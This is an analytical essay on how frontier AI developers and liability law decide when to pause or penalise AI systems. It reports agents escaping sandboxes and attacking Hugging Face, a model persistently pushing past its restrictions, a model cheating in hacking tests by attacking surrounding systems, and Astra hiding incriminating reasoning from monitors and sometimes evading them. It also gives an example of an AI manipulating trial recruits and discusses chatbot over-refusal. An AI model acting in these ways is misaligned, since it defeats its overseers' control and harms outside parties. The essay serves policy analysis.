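A company can list a danger in its rules and still miss it by monitoring too few places, as OpenAI seems to have done. OpenAI had recognised in its framework that a model with strong hacking skills might escape its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and so undermine the company's control of every other risk. It therefore required safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, when staff used such models internally on a large scale. But according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its monitoring concentrated on internal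 deployment and major training runs, and didn't cover every run in which a model used tools. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test.

The thresholds can be hard to apply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, calls the High threshold for hacking vague and points out that AI might help human hackers enormously before it could automate their work. Anthropic has had similar trouble with its threshold for AI research. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, which was a sensible way to handle the doubt and took little extra work.

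### When AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's current threshold for automated research includes a causal test. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Otherwise, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the speed of AI progress, and automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase.

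To illustrate a doubling, Anthropic supposes that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement (3 × 3). Doubling that progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI tools merely prevent a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly improvement to threefold, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. Automation has then doubled the speed of progress relative to what it would have been, since a ninefold improvement is two threefold improvements in a row. This doesn't cross the threshold, because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and steady progress suggests that it hasn't begun.

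This rule avoids two kinds of false alarm. The causal condition keeps a burst of spending on chips from triggering it, and the condition on total progress keeps it from triggering while the field moves no faster than usual. Its weakness is that a shortage can end. In the example, improvement could then jump from ninefold to 81-fold, and Anthropic would have no warning unless it predicted the end of the shortage.

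### Clauses about competitors

Many capability thresholds compare a model with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry compares the help a novice gets from a model with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A fixed baseline keeps a gradual increase in capability from going unnoticed.

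Clauses about marginal risk, the risk that a company's model adds to what already exists, use a baseline that changes as other developers release models. OpenAI's clause lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune said OpenAI was willing to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. That is a fair account of what the clause might lead to, but the clause only allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards, not to remove them.

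Anthropic's clauses mostly concern models that cross its threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly has the lead | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every competitor at this level can show strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
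| A competitor at this level has weak safety measures | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the others and describes the situation where total risk is probably highest. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider a pause even when its policy doesn't require one.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's main justification is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This may well be true, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to continue. Anthropic has added some protection against abuse of the argument. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. If the argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's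 board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

### Three developers and one weapon

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are each about to release a model that could help terrorists make a weapon. Any one of the models would be enough. The chance of an attack depends on how many of them are available:

| Models available | Chance of an attack within a year |
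|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| One | 4.0% |
| Two | 4.2% |
| Three | 4.4% |

Alder, Birch and Cedar have each promised to hold back any model that adds more than one percentage point to the chance of an attack, and each expects the other two to release theirs. Alder calculates that its model will raise the chance from 4.2% to 4.4%, an increase of 0.2 points. Birch and Cedar get the same answer for their models. All three release their models without breaking their promises, and the chance of an attack rises by 3.4 points.

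A marginal-risk clause applies the but-for test to a company, so it fails here as that test did for the two agents that deleted a hospital's backup. Meta's test also fails if "uniquely" is taken literally, because none of the three models is the only one that could help the terrorists.

It helps to limit companies to counting models that are already available, as OpenAI's clause does. The first company to release its model would then add three points, so it would have to hold back. But if a fourth company with no such policy released a similar model, Alder, Birch and Cedar could all release theirs.

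Risk can also rise in steps that are each below the one-point limit. If each of the three companies releases three new models and each model adds 0.4 points, the total rises by 3.6 points.

A 2% limit on the total risk would prevent both outcomes, but no company controls the total. If Alder alone held back, it would lose its revenue and lower the chance of an attack only from 4.4% to 4.2%. This small reduction supports Anthropic's claim that a company can achieve little by stopping alone. The three companies could achieve much more by stopping together, but someone would have to estimate the total risk and have the authority to hold all of them to the limit. Anthropic similarly recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of every frontier developer.

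### The pauses of 2026

The table covers OpenAI's pauses and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its most capable released model. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| | What OpenAI observed | Was the cause known? | What stopped | What had to happen before work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
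| **Internal trial, described in July** | A model built for long tasks kept trying to get past its restrictions | Partly: it was unusually persistent | Staff access to the model | New tests, better alignment and rebuilt monitoring |
| **After the Hugging Face breach, July** | Agents had attacked another company | Only partly at first | Research runs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | Case-by-case review under tighter security |
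| **Astra, 7 August** | Test results that might meet the Critical threshold | No accident to explain | Astra work that didn't meet new security rules | Each activity had to meet the rules |
| **Two-week pause, announced 18 August** | The breach and Astra's test results | Partly | RL training of the latest models intended for release | Better-protected training environments and wider monitoring |
| **Largest RL run, held until 28 August** | The same two developments | Partly | The run itself | Smaller trial runs and new safety and security requirements |
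| **20 September to 1 October** | A research model got limited internet access | Yes: a configuration error | RL training and internal use of frontier models | Attempted break-outs by other agents, then repairs |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September** | In tests, it didn't reliably stay within the limits set for it | Not clear | The release planned for October | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards |

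OpenAI disclosed the first of these cases itself, and IT Brief New Zealand describes it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the test failures behind the GPT-6.1 Astra decision. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) named GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time.

Anthropic also stopped some work that summer, halting external hacking tests and pausing its riskier RL environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month before the post, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests.

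### Written triggers or managers' discretion

OpenAI's decision of 7 August comes closest to following a trigger written in advance. Its framework requires extra safeguards during development once a model has reached the Critical level or looks likely to. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out this level for Astra and was pausing any work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. Astra hadn't harmed anyone, and OpenAI hadn't used it in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

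But OpenAI did less than its framework seems to require. It was supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and the 2025 framework describes safeguards for High models but not for Critical ones. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, it was still working on the new version, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and some training and testing of Astra had continued under the new controls.

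OpenAI could reply that it didn't formally rate Astra as Critical until 1 September, by which time it had decided on the safeguards. It released the model two days later. The framework can be read to allow this, but that reading lets the company avoid a halt by delaying the formal rating until its safeguards are ready.

Managers appear to have used their discretion for most of the other pauses. If OpenAI finds its safeguards aren't working as expected, its framework commits it to checking the evidence and reviewing the safeguards, but not to stopping anything. It is unclear which event led to the two-week pause. OpenAI's announcement cites both the breach and Astra's results, while Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

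Anthropic's pauses look discretionary as well. Its policy has no threshold for hacking and requires delays only in certain competitive situations. Since April 2026, the policy has stated explicitly that the company remains free to pause when not required to.

Discretion had advantages in these cases. OpenAI could stop its riskiest research runs immediately after the Hugging Face breach, more than a month before METR published its findings on how the agents had worked together. In September, it stopped far more than the affected run, even though it knew that a configuration error had let the model out. While training was paused, teams of agents tried to escape from the research environments and found other ways out, including previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Those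 routes would have stayed open if OpenAI had fixed only the configuration error.

The disadvantage is that the same company decides when to stop, what to test and whether the results are good enough. Before releasing Astra, for example, OpenAI ran simulated hacking tests in which a model could cheat by attacking the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The result is encouraging evidence about one kind of misconduct, but OpenAI designed the tests with a known incident in mind, and the next failure may be different.

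Outside checks remain limited. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The company has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

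### New triggers since the summer

OpenAI has written some triggers based on a model's behaviour instead of its abilities. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since nobody has to show what caused the behaviour, or even that it was dangerous, before the activity stops. False alarms are tolerable because the teams pause only that activity, not all of the company's training.

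The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Experts cited by Fortune estimate that OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used between $4 million and $15 million of computing, so constant monitoring may be worth the money if it prevents a few such incidents.

OpenAI has also added checks that a model must pass before moving to the next stage. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release, describes an alignment test that can block a model from internal use. By November, the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It also said it was responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, which limits the damage from unforeseen failures.

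The 30-minute rule depends on the monitors detecting the behaviour. The monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. METR and Redwood also found a flaw that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored.

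## How triggers change the conduct of those they bind

A company can rewrite a trigger it wrote itself, but it has to adapt to one that is set by law and carries a payment or penalty. It can do so by making its products safer, but also by testing less, keeping fewer records or giving the same event another name. Economists have studied these reactions most closely for two liability rules, strict liability and negligence.

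### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than it reasonably should have. Suppose that each time a developer installs its agent at a hospital, there is a 10% chance of an outage costing $1 million. A backup check costs $40,000 and lowers the chance to 4%. The table shows the cost of the check plus the expected cost of outages, assuming that courts consider it careless to skip the check.

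| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to society | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost to the developer under strict liability | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost to the developer under negligence | $100,000 | $40,000 |

Both rules make the check worth buying. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that the rules differ in how much of a risky activity they allow. Under strict liability, a developer won't go ahead with an installation that earns it $60,000, because its costs would be $80,000. Under negligence, a careful developer pays nothing for the outages that still happen, so it goes ahead and society loses $20,000.

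The argument can reverse if the activity benefits people who don't pay for it. Suppose the installation also saves other hospitals $30,000. It is now worth $90,000 to society and costs $80,000, but strict liability still stops it. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, makes this the main objection to strict liability for general-purpose AI. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used its chatbot's answer about safe medicine doses to hurt themselves, it would make the chatbot refuse such questions far more often than is good for its users. Shavell would keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't help, because the developer would receive it whether or not the chatbot answered the question.

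Strict liability is a cause-based trigger, one step below negligence on the scale of causal tests. It ignores fault, but the victim still has to show that the company's product caused the harm. If ransomware shuts down a hospital while an AI agent works harmlessly, the agent's developer owes nothing under either strict liability or negligence. If two agents each send a command that would have deleted the backup by itself, neither developer is liable under a strictly applied but-for test, however careless they were.

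### Charging every firm for the total

A tax can go further and apply regardless of which firm caused the harm. In 1988 the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed one for pollution that a regulator can measure in a lake but can't trace to particular farms. Economists call it an ambient tax because it depends on the total pollution in the surroundings.

Suppose two farms, North and South, each release two tonnes of fertiliser into a lake, and each tonne does $100 of damage. Either farm can halve its release for $60. In the simplest version of the tax, each farm pays $100 for every tonne in the lake, whoever released it.

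| | Damage | Tax on each farm | North's total cost | South's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither farm cuts | $400 | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Only North cuts | $300 | $300 | $360 | $300 |
| Both farms cut | $200 | $200 | $260 | $260 |

A farm that spends $60 on a cut saves $100 in tax whatever its neighbour does, so both farms have a reason to cut. This works only if each farm faces the whole charge. If the two split the bill for the damage equally, a cut would save the farm that made it only $50, so neither would make one.

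Under the full charge, the government can collect more than the damage. When both farms cut, it collects $400 for $200 of damage, and with 200 farms it would collect 200 times the damage. A farm that cuts can also end up paying more than one that doesn't. If North cuts but South ignores its incentive and does nothing, North pays $60 more.

Segerson's own design reduces the overpayment by setting a target. With a target of two tonnes, the farms owe nothing once both have cut. But under her design the government also pays each farm when pollution falls below the target, which gives them a reason to collude. Suppose North could remove its last tonne for $150, which would be a waste because the tonne does only $100 of damage. The government would pay each farm $100, so South could give North $75 and each would gain $25.

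Economists have tested such taxes in laboratories, with volunteers who play the polluters and earn real money. In experiments that John Spraggon published in 2002, groups facing a tax and subsidy like Segerson's came close to the target on average, although some members cut too much and others too little. When Christian Vossler, Segerson and colleagues let participants talk to one another, groups under this scheme agreed to cut pollution below the target to collect the subsidy. François Cochard and colleagues tested polluters who also harmed each other. A tax without subsidies worked well, but the version with subsidies left people worse off than no regulation. The experiments suggest that the basic incentive works, but they involved small groups playing a game with clear rules and payoffs.

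An ambient tax on AI might charge every company whose agents run in hospitals for outages above a baseline. Both companies whose agents deleted the backup would then pay, and nobody would have to study the order of the commands. The regulator would still need a presence test to decide which companies belong to the group. The larger problem is that failed disks and criminals cause outages too, and the yearly total varies by chance. A careful developer's bill would depend heavily on luck and on its competitors, and a small developer could go bankrupt because of a large one's mistakes.

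### Strict liability for catastrophes

Recent proposals for AI keep the causal test and change other parts of the trigger. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, summarises a model bill it published in July. The bill would make developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations strictly liable if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The harm could come from a single event or accumulate over any 12 months, so the bill could cover some gradual harms that California's "single incident" rule leaves out.

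The bill would stop developers from passing the cost to their customers by contract. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide that amount according to how much each had contributed to the harm. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving the model or modified versions of it. It could not defend itself by claiming that the model had acted on its own.

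The bill applies strict liability to the harms that companies are least able to pay for. A large developer could pay a $1 billion claim, but no company could pay for a pandemic. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the developer, a bigger one costs it nothing more. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets, a model that could do $200 billion of damage, and a choice of three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table follow from those figures.

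| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Programme plus expected damage | Developer's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but a developer that can lose only $5 billion will choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule would do better, because a developer that took more care might owe nothing. This is true of the advanced programme if courts treat it as reasonable care, since the developer could then spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper than $60 million.

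The incentive doesn't extend to the comprehensive programme, though Ramakrishnan thinks it does. If courts demanded that programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to escape liability, and it would do better to keep the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Even with no safety programme, a 2% chance of losing $5 billion is an expected loss of only $100 million. Executives may fear bankruptcy more than this arithmetic suggests, but the threat of losing everything the company owns after a disaster isn't enough. A regulator would have to require the programme beforehand, or make the developer buy insurance for much more than its own assets. Ramakrishnan also concludes that liability can't replace rules that apply before harm occurs.

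### Can negligence keep up with AI?

The dispute over negligence is about which questions courts would ask. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that they ask narrow ones. After a crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, an AI developer that runs all the standard tests would escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail.

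Ramakrishnan answers that courts can treat the decision to release a product as careless in itself. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too dangerous for anyone to use. A developer that told a jury it couldn't have predicted its model's behaviour would probably invite extra damages for releasing it anyway. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had tried this defence against a claim about a misaligned model.

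But the defence developers do use is close to the one that worries Weil. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, are suing OpenAI. The company has replied that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for effects on mental health, and that the model passed. If a jury accepts that as reasonable care, the family gets nothing, even if the tests were too weak to find the danger.

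Ramakrishnan would help such plaintiffs with a malfunction rule. If a model does something plainly unacceptable, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, that behaviour would count as evidence of carelessness. A judge could let the jury find against the developer without further proof of carelessness, or require the developer to prove that it had been careful. The plaintiff would still have to show that the model's behaviour led to the user's death. The rule would move negligence towards strict liability for the worst failures, though developers could still defend an honest but mistaken diagnosis.

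### Damages for what could have happened

Weil supports strict liability but accepts that it fails when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for. He proposes making developers pay before such harm occurs. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that shows it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that larger risk.

In Weil's example, an AI system recruiting for a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer severe side effects. The injured participants would receive ordinary compensation. The developer would also pay for having released a system that deceives people to reach its goals, since a more capable system with the same fault might do far more harm. Weil calls this a near miss, although people were hurt. Nobody could bring the lawsuit unless someone had been injured.

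The size of the extra payment depends on how many such warnings come before each catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a developer can pay at most $10 billion. If there are 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, charging $10 billion for each one covers the whole risk. If there are only ten, each payment would have to be $1 trillion, which is 100 times what the developer can pay, so the threat deters much less. Weil gives the same two ratios and acknowledges that the scheme needs frequent warnings, but a model that behaves well until it can do serious damage would provide none.

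Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. After the attack by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face could have sued for the cost of its investigation, and a jury would have had to decide how close the agents had come to causing something much worse. The jury's estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A possible $10 billion bill would also give a developer a very strong reason to hide small incidents that everyone else could learn from.

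### Presuming the cause in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes causation easier to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable even if they were not at fault, but the injured person must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

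Under Article 10, a court presumes that a product is defective if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. It presumes a causal link if the product is defective and such a defect typically causes that kind of damage. If a defect or causal link is excessively difficult to prove for technical or scientific reasons, the claimant has to show only that it is likely, and the court can then presume it. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

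Companies gain less from keeping poor records, because withholding records can establish the defect and a developer without records may find it hard to rebut the presumption.

The objection is that some companies will pay for harm they didn't cause, because it can be as hard for them to disprove a link as for the victim to prove one. How often this happens will depend on how national courts interpret "likely". If a chatbot causes two of every 12 crises among its users, a court should not presume from the statistics alone that it caused a particular one. The directive also leaves out many AI harms. Only individuals can claim under it, so a patient injured during a hospital outage could sue the agent's developer but the hospital could not.

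### Not looking and not reporting

All these rules give developers a reason to prevent harm, but also a reason to avoid evidence of it. If a company tests its product and finds a danger, a plaintiff can use the written findings to prove that the product caused harm and that the company knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan expects this to discourage AI developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. Makers of drugs, chemicals and cars have the same incentive, but regulators can order them to test. The public depends more on AI developers to look for dangers voluntarily.

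Causal tests can influence how a developer releases a model. Victims can trace a cyberattack more easily to a model that runs on the developer's servers than to one that the attacker has downloaded. A developer worried about lawsuits might therefore let people download the model, even though that is riskier. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability strengthens this incentive more than negligence does, because under negligence the developer also risks a jury finding the release itself careless.

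Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find a similar problem with regulators' penalties. A company can plausibly claim ignorance if it barely monitors its agents, but not if it monitors them closely, in which case it may also have to intervene whenever it sees something wrong. If monitoring reveals a problem too late to prevent harm but early enough to prove that the company knew, the company would have been better off not monitoring.

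For an incident that a company has already noticed, the decision to report can be a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a report would cost it $1 million in lawsuits and lost business, and there is a 10% chance that an unreported incident comes out anyway. In that case, the company pays the $1 million plus a fine for concealment. If H is the cost of disclosure, q the chance of discovery and F the fine, reporting is cheaper when

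F > H × (1 − q) / q

With these figures, the fine has to exceed $9 million. The maximum for a first violation in New York and Illinois is $1 million, so a company that considered only money would stay silent. If the chance of discovery rose to 50%, a fine of just over $1 million would be enough.

Companies can also reclassify events. If a hospital has to report every outage longer than an hour, it could restore access to its records for a minute after 55 minutes and describe the night as several short outages. The hospital hasn't lied or broken the rule as written, but the regulator doesn't learn of an event it wanted reported.

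### Hospitals that pay for every readmission

The best-studied penalty that largely ignores causes applies to American hospitals. Since October 2012, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, has reduced payments to hospitals whose patients return too often. The penalty first covered patients treated for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Medicare counts any unplanned readmission within 30 days, even when a pneumonia patient comes back with a broken hip. It then compares the total with the number it would expect for patients of the same age, sex and medical history.

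Ignoring why patients were readmitted may not make comparisons between hospitals much worse. *What is the impact of a clinically related readmission measure* found that counting only readmissions related to the first illness wouldn't significantly change how hospitals were assessed for pneumonia or joint replacement. Unrelated readmissions presumably affect most hospitals about equally.

The economist Atul Gupta calculates in Penn LDI's *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?* that one extra readmission can cost a hospital more than $50,000, or five to six times what Medicare pays for an average stay. *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* points out that because Medicare uses the national average as its standard, about half of hospitals will always face a penalty, even if all of them improve. Hospitals with many low-income patients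 are much more likely to be penalized.

Readmissions fell after Congress created the programme in 2010, but changes in record-keeping produced much of the measured fall. Ody, Msall and colleagues trace part of it to a new electronic form with room for more diagnoses, in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*. In November 2010, 81% of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses, the most the old form allowed. Two months later, Medicare was moving hospitals to the new form, which had room for 25, and 70% of admissions listed 11 or more.

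Patients looked sicker on paper without having become sicker, so Medicare's formula produced a higher expected readmission rate. Suppose a hospital readmits 20% of its patients, the same as the national average. If its expected rate rises from 20% to 22%, its adjusted rate falls to about 18%, although just as many patients come back. After the programme was announced, adjusted readmission rates fell 1.04 percentage points a year faster than before. Using only the first nine diagnoses on each form, Ody and colleagues put the figure at 0.54 points, which is 48% less. They attribute the difference to the new form rather than to cheating. The formula would have been hard for a hospital to manipulate because it excludes many diagnoses recorded only during the admission in question.

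Hospitals also changed how they classified patients. They can keep someone "under observation", often in the same ward with the same staff, without formally admitting them. Medicare's measure leaves these stays out. Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, examined almost nine million hospital stays between 2009 and 2015:

| | Before the programme | After penalties began | Fall |
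|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions only | 22.14% | 20.65% | 1.48 points |
| Observation stays included | 23.32% | 22.66% | 0.66 points |

With observation stays included, readmissions fell no more for the three targeted illnesses than for others. This doesn't prove evasion, because Medicare was also refusing to pay for some short admissions at the time, which gave hospitals a separate reason to use observation stays.

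Gupta's *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2021) is more positive. He compared hospitals that were more and less likely to face a penalty, rather than comparing illnesses. He concluded that hospitals' responses to the penalty explained two-thirds of the fall in readmissions and that deaths from heart attacks decreased. But he attributed only about half of the effect to better treatment. An earlier version of the paper gives changes in which patients hospitals admitted as the other mechanism. The studies agree that the raw fall in readmissions overstates the improvement, but they differ on how large the improvement was.

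The penalty could also have caused deaths, since a hospital can avoid a readmission by turning away someone who needs a bed. Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018) found in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* that deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital rose among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, but they didn't claim that the programme had caused the increase. Gupta, who has an interest in defending his own result, argues in the Penn LDI article that their study shows only a general trend. Patients may have become sicker, for instance because healthier people moved to private Medicare plans.

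The result also depends on which deaths are counted. Wadhera and colleagues' main measure covered only patients who left hospital alive. If better care keeps very ill patients alive until they go home, more of them may die afterwards even though fewer die overall. When Wadhera and colleagues included deaths in hospital, the increase in deaths among heart failure and pneumonia patients was no longer significant. This weakens the case that the penalty killed people, but the question remains open because none of these studies was a randomised trial.

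An AI regulator that penalized companies for chatbot crises could face the same problem. If it allowed more crises for a company whose users were more vulnerable to begin with, the company could appear safer by recording more of its users as vulnerable. Calculating the rate under both the old and new ways of recording, as Ody and colleagues did, would help expose this.

### Protecting those who report

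In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The crash led the US aviation regulator and NASA to set up a reporting system in 1976. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which can't punish anyone and removes the senders' names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports a violation within ten days, the regulator waives any fine or licence suspension. This protection, called a safe harbour, doesn't cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

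A safe harbour lowers the cost of disclosure instead of raising the fine for concealment. In the earlier calculation, a company facing a $1 million cost would report only if the fine exceeded $9 million. Suppose a safe harbour cut the cost of reporting to $100,000. A company that stayed silent would still have a 10% chance of paying the full $1 million, an average cost of $100,000, so any fine for concealment would make reporting cheaper. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours for AI.

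The aviation scheme protects individuals from the regulator, but an AI company may be more worried about customers, investors and lawsuits. Keeping reports confidential would help with customers and investors but leave the public uninformed. To address lawsuits, a law could bar plaintiffs from using the report as evidence while letting them prove their case from logs and witnesses. Victims would still have all the evidence they would have had if the company had not reported.

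A safe harbour also conflicts with Weil's punitive damages, which may cost a company billions for the same warning sign that the safe harbour rewards it for revealing. The two could coexist if the safe harbour covered only events that injured nobody. But companies would then again have an incentive to hide incidents with small injuries, which may be the most informative ones.

### How absolute duties soften

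A duty to achieve an outcome can become less strict when officials enforce it. European data protection law makes whoever controls the processing of personal data responsible for the result. When the Dutch tax authority's scoring system wrongly marked thousands of minority benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters, the authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate. Reed and colleagues recount that the data protection regulator rejected this argument because the authority had chosen to use the system.

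Reed and colleagues find that such duties are less absolute in practice. Regulators publish guidance on how to comply, and their enforcement policies often suggest that a company that followed it will only have to fix the problem going forward. Regulators also expect companies to have systems for managing risk. Even a good system can't prevent every failure, so a severe penalty for an isolated one is hard to justify. The duty turns into something like due diligence, which is more demanding than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee. Reed and colleagues, whose project was funded by Microsoft, read rules and policies but didn't count penalties, so their work doesn't show how often regulators are lenient.

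If companies expect this leniency, they will spend money on whatever earns it. Some of that spending makes people safer, such as training staff to stop a misbehaving AI agent. But a written procedure that nobody uses may look just as good to an inspector. Reed and colleagues also warn that oversight of AI agents can become only for show when the overseers can't tell why an agent acted as it did.

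## Matching the causal test to the response

Even an honest company usually has to report an incident before anyone knows what caused it. The regulator then has to either restrain an AI system that may be harmless or leave it in use when it may still be hurting people. How sure the regulator should be that the system caused the incident depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### Acting before the cause is known

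Suppose hospitals around a country start losing access to patient records, and many of them use the same AI agent. Investigators need four weeks to find out whether the agent is responsible. Three quantities matter:

- p is the probability that the agent is responsible.
- h is the weekly harm that suspending the agent avoids if it is responsible, minus the cost of doing without it.
- c is the weekly cost of suspending the agent if it isn't responsible.

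Waiting is a mistake only if the agent is responsible, so its expected cost is ph a week. Acting first is a mistake only if the agent isn't responsible, so its expected cost is (1 − p)c a week. Acting first is therefore better when ph > (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

p > c / (c + h)

Suppose h is $80 million a week, c is $20 million a week and p is 0.3. Over four weeks, the expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × $80 million × 4 = $96 million, and the expected cost of acting first is 0.7 × $20 million × 4 = $56 million. Because p is above the break-even probability of 0.2, the regulator should suspend the agent even though it is probably harmless.

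Doctors make a similar choice when a patient may have a disease. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two probability thresholds for this choice. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, the doctor neither tests nor treats. If it is above the upper threshold, the doctor treats without testing. If it is between the two, the doctor orders a test and uses the result to decide whether to treat.

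A regulator's inquiry takes weeks, so the regulator also has to decide what happens in the meantime. Suppose the inquiry costs $5 million and always finds the right answer, and that without one the regulator's first decision would stand for 50 weeks. With the same h and c, the cheapest choices are:

| Probability that the agent is responsible | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.14% | Do nothing |
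| 0.14% to 20% | Investigate while the agent keeps running |
| 20% to 99.5% | Suspend the agent and investigate |
| Above 99.5% | Restrict the agent without an inquiry |

An inquiry is worthwhile almost everywhere because skipping it risks another 46 weeks of the wrong policy. A less reliable inquiry would be worthwhile over a narrower range.

### What moves the break-even point

The result depends on the kind of harm and the kind of restraint. Each row of this table changes one assumption in the hospital example.

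| Change | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| The harm doubles every week | 6% |
| If responsible, the agent has a 5% chance of causing a permanent $10 billion loss during the inquiry | 9% |
| A mistaken suspension permanently drives away customers worth $200 million | 47% |
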